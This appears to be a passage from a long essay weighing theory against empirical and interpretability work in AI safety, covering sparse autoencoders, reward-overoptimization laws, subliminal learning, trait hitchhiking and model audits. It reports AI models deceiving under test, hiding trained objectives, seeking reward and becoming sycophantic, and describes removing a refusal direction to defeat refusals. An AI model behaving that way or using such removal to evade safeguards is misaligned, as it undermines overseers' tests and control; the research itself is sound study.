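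They fitted the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with new jailbreaks. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new material. A detector using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the new material, and retraining the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe applied to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE loses information the task needs.

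The SAE did help to expose flaws in the data. For instance, harmful examples ended in brackets more or less often than harmless ones, and a detector could have learned that formatting difference. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could spot such flaws about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they said they were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they found a strong simple method to compare them with.

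In March 2025, the DeepMind team decided to put less effort into basic SAE research, based on its own results and similar ones elsewhere. It said that SAEs were still useful for exploration but that the field had probably over-invested in them. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team attributed its slow progress partly to improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features without knowing how much accuracy any practical use required. It still rated SAEs highly for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but recommended building a purpose-built dataset when people already know what they are looking for. It also noted that SAEs had done no better than a simple steering vector in Anthropic's work against evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

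### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

Tests of SAEs have become harsher. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a trial on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation. This is a serious problem for judging SAEs by their reconstruction. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a problem with automated scores for how readable a feature is. If these scores don't separate trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, from random ones, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

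Anthropic's interpretability team still uses SAEs, and in *Circuits Updates* (2026), a June collection of preliminary notes, it calls them a valuable tool for characterising safety-related behaviour. The researchers typically start with transcripts in which a model did something worrying, look for important features active there, and use those features to monitor other transcripts or to trace how the model produced the behaviour.

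They also report that the work is unwieldy because a short transcript can produce thousands or even millions of feature activations, many of them about safety-irrelevant matters such as grammar. To reduce the number of activations, junior researchers in an Anthropic programme trained SAEs on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation, using an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B. An AI judge preferred these features to ordinary SAE features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying one turn out of ten, scoring 74% against 95% for ordinary SAE features. Both sets of features came from SAEs, so the figures don't show whether either beats a simpler method.

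The two companies' findings are compatible. DeepMind's researchers had labelled examples of a known target, the situation linear probes are designed for, while Anthropic's investigators often don't know what they will find. On this evidence, SAEs are useful for some safety work but fall far short of providing the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues wanted.

### What the toy model added

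The idea of superposition and the method of sparse autoencoders both had precedents. Elhage and colleagues credit earlier work suggesting that the internal code for a word with several meanings is a superposition of the codes for each meaning. Neuroscientists developed sparse coding in the 1990s, and computer scientists were using autoencoders with sparsity penalties by 2006.

Researchers had already applied the two ideas together to a language model. Eighteen months before the toy model, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, assumed that each activation in BERT, an older language model from Google, was a sum of a few entries from a dictionary with more entries than the activation had dimensions. They called this a "sparse linear superposition". One dictionary entry responded to the word "left" only when it meant "departed". In the model's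 fourth layer, the strength of that entry's response was enough to identify the verb with a score of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. The group included LeCun and Bruno Olshausen, one of the neuroscientists who had developed sparse coding.

Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training produces superposition, and worked out when it does. After that, a researcher with a dictionary of readable features could no longer dismiss the overlap as just a convenient way to describe the network. Yun and colleagues had offered dictionary learning as a visualisation tool, but the toy model also gave safety researchers grounds to think that solving the same mathematical problem might let them check a model for dangerous behaviour.

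Its record of prediction is thinner. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, as superposition formed. They inferred, for instance, that a network trained to resist such attacks should perform worse because it has to give up features, but they hesitated to claim that superposition explains the vulnerability of real systems. A better-known success concerns a related idea. Researchers had trained a network on the board game Othello, and simple probes failed to find the state of the board in its activations. Chris Olah, one of the toy model's creators, suggested that the network might still represent the board as directions, using different features. Neel Nanda then found the directions, which distinguished "my colour" from "opponent's colour" instead of black from white.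 This risky prediction came true, and it supports the toy model's assumption that features are directions, but it doesn't test whether those directions overlap.

Toy models have also been used to test tools. Sharkey and colleagues could tell that their SAE worked, and the 2026 sanity checks could show other SAEs failing, only because researchers had invented the features and so knew the right answer. Researchers are still building such models. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), from Anthropic, studies connections that exist between features only because the features overlap. These connections make it hard to generalise from an explanation of one output to an explanation of a model's behaviour.

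Dictionary learning would probably have reached large language models without the toy model. Yun and colleagues were already close to applying it there, and the superposition hypothesis was circulating among interpretability researchers. The toy model probably brought the method to safety researchers sooner and led them to put more effort into it. Sharkey and colleagues' account is direct evidence of this influence, though they could not know what others would have done without the toy model. If the field put too much effort into SAEs, as the DeepMind team suspects, it did so partly because the toy model was persuasive.

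### Whether toy models outdid theory

There is a good case that the toy model counts as theory by Simon and colleagues' standard. They include solvable simplified networks in theory and say that theorists need more of them that isolate one nonlinear effect, as the two-feature network does. Elhage and colleagues also began their mathematical explanation with a central result of deep learning theory, the equations that Saxe and colleagues had derived for linear networks. In those networks, the benefit of storing another feature competes with interference, and interference always outweighs it once every dimension is in use. Elhage and colleagues then showed how the ReLU changes this balance.

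There are also reasons not to credit the toy model to learning mechanics. Learning mechanics studies the course of training, while Elhage and colleagues mostly studied finished networks and called their look at training a "brief detour". They solved only the smallest cases exactly and found most of the larger patterns by experiment. They were also doing interpretability research, which Simon and colleagues treat as a separate science. LawrenceC was judging learning mechanics as a field, so it is reasonable to count only what its own researchers have produced. A funder deciding between research groups might do the same, but someone asking whether mathematical models of neural networks can help safety should include the toy model.

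More seriously, LawrenceC's comparison applies two standards. LawrenceC discounts mu-parameterization because engineers had other ways to reach it, but credits the toy models for SAEs even though dictionary learning was decades old and Yun and colleagues had already tried it on a language model. If having another route cancels credit, the toy models lose much of theirs, and if it doesn't, mu-parameterization counts as a practical success for theory. LawrenceC's claim could still be right, since an SAE used in a safety audit may matter more to safety than a cheaper training run. But that would be a judgment about which uses count as safety, and it wouldn't show that simple models are more productive than theory.

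## Empirical regularities: fitted laws and later derivations

The toy model of superposition began with a network small enough to solve, whereas the scaling laws began with measurements of full-sized ones. Within one family of networks, the loss L falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data or the amount of computation. For computation C, the law is

L = a · C^(−b), or equivalently log L = log a − b log C

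so the measurements lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. To fit the law, a researcher trains networks of several sizes and reads a and b off the line. If b is 0.05, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%. To derive the law, a theorist would have to start from the data and the training rule, show that the loss must follow a power law, and calculate b without looking at the measurements. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, none of which can yet predict the exponents in realistic settings: natural data may vary along relatively few dimensions, the tasks themselves may contain power laws, or superposition may be responsible. They still count the laws as evidence that a theory is emerging, because Kepler's and Boyle's laws also began as patterns in measurements and got their explanations later. The comparison is fair, but it supports a claim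 about the future. For now, as with the measured slope of two, the credit belongs to the people who took the measurements.

### Reward overoptimization

Safety training has fitted laws too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model stands in for human raters, and developers had often noticed that answers get worse when they push too hard for a high reward score. Measuring this effect carefully with human raters takes an enormous number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it without them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

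Gao and two colleagues, all at OpenAI, treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. With 90% of the labels, they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as imperfect copies. Then they optimised a language model's answers against a copy and tracked the gold model's score.

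They also measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the changed model gives. It is zero for an unchanged model and 1 if each of those answers has become about 2.7 times as likely as before. They wrote their laws in terms of its square root, d.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the copy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the training changes the language model's weights. With the gold score R set to zero at the start, they found

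best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. In both cases the gold score climbs, peaks and falls, while the copy's own score keeps rising.

Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at ln d = α/β − 1 and falls back to zero at ln d = α/β, where d is about 2.7 times as large. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero by d = 7.4. A developer who watched only the copy's score would see steady improvement throughout.

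Several of the findings are relevant to safety training. β fell smoothly as reward models grew, so larger ones could withstand more optimisation before the gold score began to fall. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be very sensitive to their settings.

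They also used the law to analyse repeated feedback, in which developers collect fresh human judgments during training and fit a new reward model each time. Suppose there are k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and the constants stay the same. The total is k · (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), which simplifies to

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

so repeating the process adds βd ln k. The formula must fail for very large k, and nobody knew how large. Anthropic researchers had already recommended fresh feedback earlier in 2022, so the practice came before the law. What the law added was an estimate of how much the practice should help.

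Gao and colleagues chose their formulas by trying out different forms. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. They did manage to explain part of the pattern. Suppose the copy's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then an answer that the copy scores x above average is better in truth by only

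x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

on average. If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. This accounts for a steady gap between the two scores. But under this model the real gain always rises with the apparent one, and in the experiments it eventually fell. Gao and colleagues put the fall down mainly to answers unlike any the reward model had seen in training. A reward model might learn, for instance, that longer answers tend to be better, and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This is plausible, but they didn't derive the ln d term from it.

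Gao and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of their set-up. The gold model is right by definition, so the experiments can't show what happens when raters themselves prefer the wrong thing, such as flattery. The language models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and the researchers thought the laws might break down once models could.

### Predictions outside the fit

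A regularity does not seem to become theory just by correctly predicting a case that nobody fitted it to, if that case merely lies further along the same curve. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. They then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, where it is about 10, and the formula's prediction was accurate. Scaling laws also predict new cases whenever an engineer extrapolates correctly to a larger model. If such predictions were enough, both would count as theory, although nobody can derive either of them.

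A fitted law faces a harder test when the conditions change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers training methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, with no reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgments of which answer is better in place of a gold score. The formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), did about as well. So the rise and fall in quality also appeared with the new methods, but the evidence for the particular formula was weak.

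*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data in the original experiments but did not find an explicit law for its effect. This gap matters to anyone paying for human feedback.

Engineers found that they could double the batch size (the number of examples in each training step), double the learning rate and halve the number of steps, and training would follow nearly the same path. A short calculation explains why. The gradient from a batch of B examples is the true gradient plus noise with variance σ²/B. Two steps at learning rate η move the weights by 2η times the gradient, with noise of variance 2η²σ²/B. One step with the batch size and learning rate both doubled moves the weights by the same amount, with noise of variance (2η)²σ²/(2B), which also equals 2η²σ²/B.

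Language model developers mostly use optimisers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by its recent typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, that size shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the batch size. A larger batch therefore already lengthens the step by a factor of √B, and the learning rate only needs to rise by another √B. Theorists argued for this square-root rule in 2022. An engineer who knew only the fitted rule and applied it to Adam would have multiplied the learning rate by 16 for a batch 16 times as large, but under the theory the right factor was 4.

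This suggests a stricter test, under which a regularity becomes theory only when someone can explain it well enough to work out how it changes under new conditions. The batch-size rule passes this test, but scaling laws do not yet.

### Mu-parameterization

Mu-parameterization, or µP, went in the other direction, from theory to an engineering rule. A very small network shows the problem it solves. Take one input, n hidden units, one output and no nonlinearity, so that f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢx. Set x = 1, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the output. One step of gradient descent changes each aᵢ by −ηgwᵢ and each wᵢ by −ηgaᵢ, so the output changes by about

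−ηg(Σᵢ wᵢ² + Σᵢ aᵢ²)

In the usual set-up, the wᵢ start with a typical size of 1 and the aᵢ with 1/√n, so the two sums are about n and 1. At a fixed learning rate, the change in output grows in proportion to n, so the best learning rate shrinks as the network gets wider and the engineer has to search for it again. Dividing the learning rate by n steadies the output, but each wᵢ then moves by only about ηg/n^1.5, which is a thousandth of ηg at n = 100 and a millionth at n = 10,000. A very wide network therefore hardly changes its internal features, which is called the lazy regime.

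The remedy is to start the aᵢ smaller, at a typical size of 1/n, and to use a learning rate of ηn for the wᵢ and η/n for the aᵢ. The output then changes by about −2ηg at any width, and each wᵢ moves by about ηg. An engineer can find a good η on a narrow network and use it on a wide one. The powers of n differ for Adam.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu reached the general rule by studying infinitely wide networks. According to Simon and colleagues, Yang and Hu write each setting as a constant times a power of the width and ask which powers keep training stable and useful as the width goes to infinity. Under every acceptable choice, the features either freeze or evolve, and µP is the choice under which they evolve. In one test on transformers of different widths, the best learning rate fell as the width grew under the standard set-up but stayed nearly constant under µP.

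In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned hyperparameters on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run, whereas each trial at full size would have taken as much as a whole run.

Still, the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well. The derivation concerns networks of infinite width, while the width of a real network is much smaller than the size of its dataset. Transfer is useful only if the best settings converge quickly as width grows, and the infinite limit doesn't show how quickly they do. Later researchers found that a few statistics of the network, which approximately determine the best settings, do converge quickly under µP. Experiments thus showed that the rule derived from theory works at practical sizes.

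LawrenceC, who discounts µP because engineers had simpler routes to it, points out in the comments under *Quick Paper Review* that Yang himself derives much of the scaling from a linear network. The small calculation above supports this for the central idea, since it needs only algebra and no infinite limit. It is still a derivation from the training rule, and it passes the stricter test because it predicts the learning rate at widths nobody has tested. The infinite-width analysis added an assurance that there are only two kinds of behaviour to choose between, so engineers needn't keep searching for a third.

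The evidence that µP is used in large training runs is mixed. In 2023 the chip maker Cerebras reported that µP improved accuracy and the transfer of settings in its own family of language models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. But LawrenceC writes that, according to deep learning engineers, academic theories of this kind have not been useful in practice for large language models. This account is second-hand, and LawrenceC doesn't say how many engineers held this view or where they worked. It also excludes theory that companies develop in-house, which would include any adapted version of µP. The largest developers seldom publish how they choose learning rates, so outsiders can't tell whether they use µP.

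### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues published an experiment and a theorem together, which makes it harder to divide the credit between theory and empirical science. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and ask it for something unrelated, such as continuations of the sequence "845, 778, 982". They then train a "student" model on the teacher's numbers, which contain no reference to the trait. Sometimes the student still acquires the trait and, when asked for its favourite animal, replies "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

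Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They did not see it when the teacher and student came from different base models. The effect matters for safety because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. If a bad trait can pass through harmless-looking numbers, developers can't rely on reading the text to filter it out.

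The theorem concerns a teacher and a student that start with the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose a small training step moves the teacher by εv, where v points downhill on the loss that instils the trait. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about εJv, where J holds the slopes of the output with respect to the parameters. Training the student to copy the teacher, with squared error as the loss, moves the student by ηεJᵀJv. The part of that movement that lies along v is proportional to

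v · JᵀJv = ‖Jv‖²

which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher or sideways, but never away. Unless Jv is zero, a small enough step also lowers the student's loss on the trait. Nothing in the argument depends on the input, which could be numbers, code or anything else. It does depend on the shared starting point, and this fits the failure between different base models.

The theorem describes only one tiny training step and doesn't indicate how strong the effect will be after ordinary training. It also applies only by analogy to the cat experiment, where an instruction gave the teacher its obsession and its weights did not change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The study covers only open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning procedure. If the paper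 is right, the theorem could still be true, but whether the effect is noticeable would depend on LoRA.

The experiment deserves most of the credit. Cloud and colleagues offered the theorem to help explain what they had found, and a developer who had only the theorem would have no reason to worry about a push that might be too small to detect. The theorem does give a reason to expect the effect with other kinds of data and other networks, which no number of cat experiments could do. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a simple image classifier, which is very unlike a chatbot. This result lends the theorem some support, but they published the result and the theorem together, so it isn't clear that the theorem came first.

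### Selection during reinforcement learning

Theorists have also begun to write mathematics specifically for safety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make some traits of a model more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues write that discussion of this question relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give people common ground for testing them. They also tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

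A month earlier, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, had taken up a similar question and arrived at an equation from evolutionary biology. Give every answer a trait score s, which might be 1 if the answer defers to the user's mistaken hint and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average trait level T then changes by

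ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

which is the covariance of ω and s. If half of a model's answers defer, and a step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the rest by 0.8, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and deference rises from 50% to 60%. George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. A second term appears if the scores themselves can change, as they might when researchers measure a trait inside the network. A trait can therefore spread without any reward of its own if it tends to occur in answers that earn reward. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

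They tested the equation on a language model with about half a billion parameters, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time, then tested every model on the same 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. Each question had four options, so a model that can't do the sum gains more from following a suggestion that is right half the time than from guessing. The equation closely tracked the rise in sycophancy throughout training.

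The close match shows that Soubki and colleagues' sampling method works, but it is not evidence that anyone could have foreseen the sycophancy. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* explains that the Price equation is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any population whatever happens to it. Without further assumptions, it can't predict change beyond the immediate response. Soubki and colleagues calculate ω from how probable each answer is under the updated model, so they need the new model to "predict" how it differs from the old one.

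A forecast requires an assumption about how reward changes probabilities. Suppose each step multiplies an answer's probability by 1 + c(r − r̄), where r is its reward, r̄ is the average reward and c is a small constant. Then ΔT = c · Cov(r, s), and a developer could measure that covariance on the current model before taking the step. In a real network, reinforcing one answer also changes the probabilities of others, so the forecast could be wrong, and its errors would measure how much this assumption leaves out.

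In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers scored several candidate answers from a model and used the scores to select training targets. According to their own proposition, selection should matter only if the higher-scoring answers are more or less aligned than the others. The measured difference was small, so selection should have had little effect. Yet the model's alignment changed a great deal, and training with no selection did as well or nearly as well as any other method. The researchers concluded that the choice of prompts and the style of the answers mattered more. The proposition may be correct about selection, but most of the change in this experiment had other causes.

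Apollo Research draws a falsifiable prediction from its framework. With a fixed amount of computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. *Physics of RL*, a post describing a mathematical toy model, makes this hypothesis more specific. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. That would be a scaling law for a safety problem, derived before any measurement.

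The evidence on real models is unsettled. In July 2026 researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader and some other authority, such as its users, wanted different things. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both results could fit the theory if Olmo 3's training was less varied than o3's, but OpenAI has not published enough about o3's training for outsiders to check.

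## Findings about model internals

Interpretability researchers want to know how a network produces a particular answer. Researchers can fit a reward law, or follow a trait through training with Price's equation, without knowing this. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and say it has stayed largely qualitative because researchers can't define a feature like "dog" mathematically and then check whether a network has it. Nobody can write a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values, so someone has to look at what activates the feature and judge whether it represents dogs. The field also doesn't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

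By the stricter standards for theory, then, most findings about internals are not theory, because they come without proofs or predicted numbers. Some of them do predict what will happen when a researcher intervenes. The Google DeepMind team gives an example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*: the claim that a single direction r in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If that is true, a researcher who removes the direction from every activation h should be able to get harmful answers. For an r of length one, the removal is

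h′ = h − (h · r) r

so that h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0) give (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues tried this on open chat models in 2024, and the models largely stopped refusing. The prediction could have failed, which counts in its favour, but it came from looking at trained models and not from the training rule. It also helps attackers at least as much as defenders.

Findings about internals also give theorists something to explain. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network that had learned to add as people do on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. The network had turned the numbers into waves. To add a and b, it gave each candidate answer c a score of roughly

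Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the number of hours and k runs over a few frequencies. At the right answer, every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at once. Theorists, including Kunin, have since studied why training arrives at such waves. Here the theory followed the interpretability, and neither was meant to make a chatbot safer.

Simon and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have recently split into an ambitious camp, which wants full explanations of networks, and a pragmatic camp, which wants interventions that work in particular cases. The pragmatic camp's best-known example comes from a release audit in September 2025.

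### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on 100 honeypots, invented situations in which a model could do something wrong and apparently get away with it. In one, the model has been leaking a company's techniques, a compliance scan is about to find the evidence, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the files without the deletion being logged. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model misbehaved on none of the honeypots, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had misbehaved on about 11%.

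More than 80% of the model's answers also included a remark that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception came partly from recognizing that it was being tested. A tester who only reads answers can't easily tell whether a model refuses because it behaves well or because it thinks someone is watching.

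Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the recognition from inside. The team collected 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team had picked four of these because they grew more active on misalignment tests over the course of post-training, including one that it labelled "fake or suspicious content". The other four directions came from pairs of prompts. One prompt stated that the assistant was undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and its partner stated that the assistant was having a conversation with a user. The team recorded the model's activations at the end of each prompt and subtracted one from the other:

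v = h(testing) − h(conversation)

Whatever the two prompts share mostly cancels, and v should be left with the difference between being tested and not being tested. While the model worked through a honeypot, the team subtracted a multiple of this steering vector from its activations at every word:

h′ = h − c·v

If the strength c is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. The team chose c by trial and error.

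Suppressing each of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, on at most 8–9% of the prompts. Most of the directions produced misbehaviour on 1% to 5% of prompts, or none. Subtracting ten random SAE features at the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so the strength of the intervention alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

A steering vector meant to reduce a model's recognition of tests might also reduce the weight it gives to ethics. Suppose one number in the activations represents how strongly the model recognises a test and another represents how much weight it gives to ethics. Subtracting twice the vector (1, 0) lowers only the first. Subtracting twice the vector (1, 0.5) also lowers the ethics number by 1, and the model might then misbehave even if recognising the test had never restrained it. Anthropic couldn't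 rule this out, but thought it less likely because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct.

The 8%, now the best-known number from the audit, was the highest rate that any of the 14 directions produced, and on a set of this size it amounts to eight or nine prompts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents it as the rate of misalignment that the steering revealed, which is a stronger reading than the evidence supports. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, the model recognised the test every time, and steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, which is one or a few cases. It recognised a test about financial crimes only 10% of the time, and misbehaviour stayed at zero. An earlier version of the model reacted much more strongly to steering, so some of the improvement during training was probably real.

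The team also checked whether the features mattered when nobody was interfering with them. In 1,000 answers from the earlier version, the activity of the four growing features predicted which answers were bad better than chance, but only weakly. Recognising tests seems to have been one of several influences on the model's behaviour. Anthropic concluded that the model was fairly well aligned and that its tests needed to be more realistic.

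### What each label credits

The DeepMind team calls the audit a project best done by mechanistic interpretability researchers, "despite not being mech interp". The team doesn't count it as mech interp because the key result was an application and added little understanding, but says these researchers are suited to the work because they have built up skill in working with a model's internals. On this view, the researchers' skills deserve more credit than their field's discoveries about networks.

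Interpretability can be seen as measurement or as engineering, and both descriptions fit the audit well and make it a contribution to safety practice. If interpretability is measurement, it deserves credit for improving an unreliable test. Anthropic had a score of zero that it had good reason to distrust, and steering gave it an idea of how far off the score might be. If interpretability is engineering, the credit belongs to the steering technique, which can work whether or not anyone knows why. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand the mechanism behind the effect.

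Theory gets much less credit, because nobody derived the strength of the steering or predicted the 8%. The method does rely on the assumption behind the toy model of superposition, that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activations, and Simon and colleagues cite work on that idea going back to 2013. But researchers had adopted the assumption because it kept working. The toy model could get a small share of the credit if any explanatory model counts as theory, but none if theory has to derive predictions from the training rule.

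By comparing SAE features at different stages of training, the team found that signs of the model recognising tests had grown in its internals as well as in its answers. The DeepMind team still judges SAEs harshly, because in its account the best method was a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, made the same point in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

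Anthropic's results are slightly more favourable to SAEs. In longer audits where another model played a user over many turns, two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts that contrasted fictional with real scenarios, and the other was the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content. The team scaled all the SAE features to a standard size but left the prompt-pair vectors at different sizes, so some of the differences may reflect vector size. It is fair to conclude that SAEs did not beat a method that needs much less compute, but the audit doesn't show that they were clearly worse.

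Ordinary reading of transcripts deserves a share too, since the first sign of trouble was the model's own remarks about tests. Another of Anthropic's methods used no activations at all. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the team exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one:

amplified score = new + α (new − old)

If the new model gives a word a score of 2 and the old one gives it 1, amplifying the difference with α = 1 raises the score to 3. The amplified model more often said it was being tested, and said so earlier. Anthropic reported this method as part of its interpretability investigation, although it requires only the output scores of both models.

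### Four teams and a hidden objective

Sonnet 4.5 had no known answer to check the tools against, but Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had already built a case that did. Earlier in 2025 they trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever reward models score highly, including things those models favour by mistake. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, Marks and his colleagues also trained the model not to reveal this objective. They then asked teams who knew nothing about the training to investigate the model. The teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data, though not every team had all three.

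Three of the four teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. Interpretability researchers often cite the exercise as a success, and the winning teams used SAEs among other tools. But according to the DeepMind paper, success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. That team also had no access to the model's internals, so its failure doesn't show how much each mattered. Someone with the data could find documents describing the mistakes that reward models make, which would nearly reveal the objective. An outside auditor will rarely have the data, and a developer looking at a naturally trained model may have far too much of it to know what to search for.

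Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger version of the test to find out which tools matter. They gave each copy of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. With two ways of implanting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, this made 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

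Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and requires no access to activations. It used a helper model to write many plain-text openings, without the usual chat formatting, and the target model continued them, sometimes producing information that it did not give in conversation. Tools that read or changed the internals helped with the easiest group of models, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. SAEs gave little benefit on any group, and steering the models towards honesty lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3%.

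The easiest models to audit were those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Marks and colleagues also used such documents, so their exercise may have been easier than a real case. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes neglected a tool or failed to turn good evidence into a guess. A skilled person might learn more from an SAE than Haiku did.

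Later tools have done better without the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, describe one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It works like an SAE, but the code in the middle is ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns an activation h into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce the error

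‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. A description that leaves out something important will usually rebuild h badly, so the descriptions grow more informative. On an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, investigators with this tool beat those without it, and could succeed without seeing any training data. Nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true, however, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

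*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) raises doubts about how much auditors need SAEs to find hidden behaviours. It studies single neurons, which the superposition hypothesis had made look unpromising. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had added. Steering models with these neurons also worked about as well as steering with trained methods. If these results hold up on larger models, the problem that SAEs solve is less pressing than Elhage and colleagues thought.

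### Potts and Hendrycks on the same record

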